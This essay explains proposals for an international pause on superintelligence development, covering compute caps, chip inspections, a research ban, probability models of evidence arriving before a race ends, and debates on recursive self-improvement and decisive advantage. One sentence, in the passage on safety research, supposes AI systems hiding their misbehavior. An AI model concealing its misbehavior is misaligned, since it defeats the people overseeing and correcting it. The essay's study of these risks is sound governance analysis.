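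In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a halt that might last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers doubt that developers can make superintelligence safe in time. The United States and China would lead a coalition that eventually included nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years.

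The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Runs of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing models.

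To find the chips, governments would combine sales records, spying, data on power consumption and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

The most controversial part is a ban on research into better training methods. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take only 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. A single breakthrough could cause much of this drop at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the operations needed by a factor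 of about seven. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

Research is harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues think it can be inspected because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods. A new method in a permitted model would be evidence that someone had broken the research ban. Inspecting research still seems the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can have an idea without using a data center.

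The plan leaves existing chips in place, so a country that openly quit could start training again quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to intervene. But a country could then no longer answer a breach by restarting its own program, and would have to rely on sanctions or, in the end, on sabotage or force.

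Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after years of success in making AI follow human intentions, a consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, gives specific dates. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without government action, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. A five-year pause is far longer than the 19 months in the earlier example, so it would need cheaper inspections, faster responses or greater benefits from cooperating.

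The two plans also differ on when to stop. Scher and colleagues want to halt before AI can automate AI research. Once developers have trained a dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires much more intrusive inspections. METR's estimate that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic by October 2026 suggests little time remains for the earlier halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to impose a halt, and suggest building up to it, starting with transparency measures.

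### Whether the evidence comes first

A pause that depends on learning is useful only if the lesson arrives in time. Suppose events that would persuade the rivals to settle, such as a frightening accident, arrive at an average rate of *m* a year. Final outcomes, meaning a decisive victory or a disaster, arrive at a rate of *h*. If both arrive at random and at constant rates, the chance that a persuasive event comes first is

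*m*/(*m* + *h*).

If a persuasive event happens once a year on average, and the race takes ten years on average to be decided, the chance that a persuasive event comes first is 91%. If both take one year on average, the chance is 50%. If the rivals need three such events before they will settle, the chances that they settle before the race is decided fall to 75% and 12.5%.

They also need time to act. If negotiating a pause and setting up inspections takes *d* years, the chance of completing both before the race ends is

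*m*/(*m* + *h*) × e<sup>−*hd*</sup>.

| Persuasive events per year | Final outcomes per year | Chance that the evidence comes first | Chance that it comes a year or more before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 18% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 33% |

In the last row, everything about AI happens ten times as fast as in the first row, but people still need a year to respond. The evidence is just as likely to come before the race is decided, but the rivals are much less likely to have time to use it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) make the same point about institutions in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Institutions already take years to understand a new technology, they write, and may not speed up when AI does. They add that rapid progress could get governments to pay attention sooner.

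A short pause can improve the rivals' chance of learning enough in time to act, even if they learn more slowly while it lasts. Suppose a pause reduced persuasive events from one a year to one every two years, and final outcomes from one a year to one every twenty years. The chance that the rivals would be persuaded with at least a year left to act would rise from 18% to 86%. This would be a reason to pause before the evidence was conclusive, but the rivals would have to agree to the pause without the evidence that was expected to persuade them.

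### Whether the race has a finish line

How often final outcomes occur depends partly on whether anyone can win. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition between the United States and China has no finish line. The space race ended with a Moon landing, but a country with the best AI would still have to stay ahead the next year. In their view, one country could win permanently only by conquering the other, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission.

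Arbel and Tokson's main evidence is how quickly knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept quiet about how it had built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. They admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those leads depend on factories and experience that are harder to copy.

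If they are right, a pause should be easier to keep. A cheater would gain only a temporary advantage, and its rival could respond by racing again, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms earn profits throughout the race and none wins outright. But a race that nobody can win could still end in disaster, so *h* would fall only by the chance of a decisive victory.

The main counterargument is that AI could start improving itself so fast that a small lead would become overwhelming. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes two forms of rapid self-improvement. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labor or computing power. In an intelligence explosion, capabilities would become infinite within a finite time.

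*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows why it is much harder for AI capabilities to become infinite by a particular date. Suppose AIs doing AI research double their own speed in two years. Working twice as fast, they double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. This works only if the time needed to build each generation of AI (the "generation time") can shrink toward zero. If it can't fall below some minimum, capabilities can't become infinite on any date, however large each improvement is. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, because training a model or building a chip factory takes time. He thinks progress might speed up, settle at a faster steady rate and eventually level off.

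A race could still end abruptly without an infinite explosion in capability. Suppose a follower stays six months behind the leader. The follower has 84% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every two years, 25% if it doubles every three months, and less than 2% if it doubles every month. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would bring the exponential growth that a lasting advantage requires, and expect rivals to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. In this example, though, growth is exponential in all three cases and the follower always reaches the leader's present level in six months, but the faster the growth, the more the leader could do in the meantime.

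The percentages depend on how people measure capability. Ord points out that progress in computer chess looks steady on the usual rating scale but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A large measured lead might not decide a conflict between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But a mistaken belief that the race has a finish line could still provoke a preventive attack.

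The past few years mostly support Arbel and Tokson, since rivals have repeatedly caught up within months. But people did most of the research in that period. If AI shortens the time between generations of models enough, a delay of a few months could matter far more. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would take away the chance to learn from moderately dangerous ones. In the formula, *m* could fall just as *h* was rising.

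Safety research might speed up less than other AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest it could be harder to automate because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehavior. If safety research fell from half the speed of racing to a fifth, the lowest hazard at which firms in Fudenberg and Koh's example can pace would rise from 0.1 to 0.16, so two firms facing a hazard of 0.15 could no longer sustain pacing.

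Developers could measure some of this now. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, and Chan and colleagues want them to track whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. Rivals negotiating a pause would need both figures, because generation times affect how much a six-month lead is worth, and the relative speed-up of safety research affects how long the pause would have to last.
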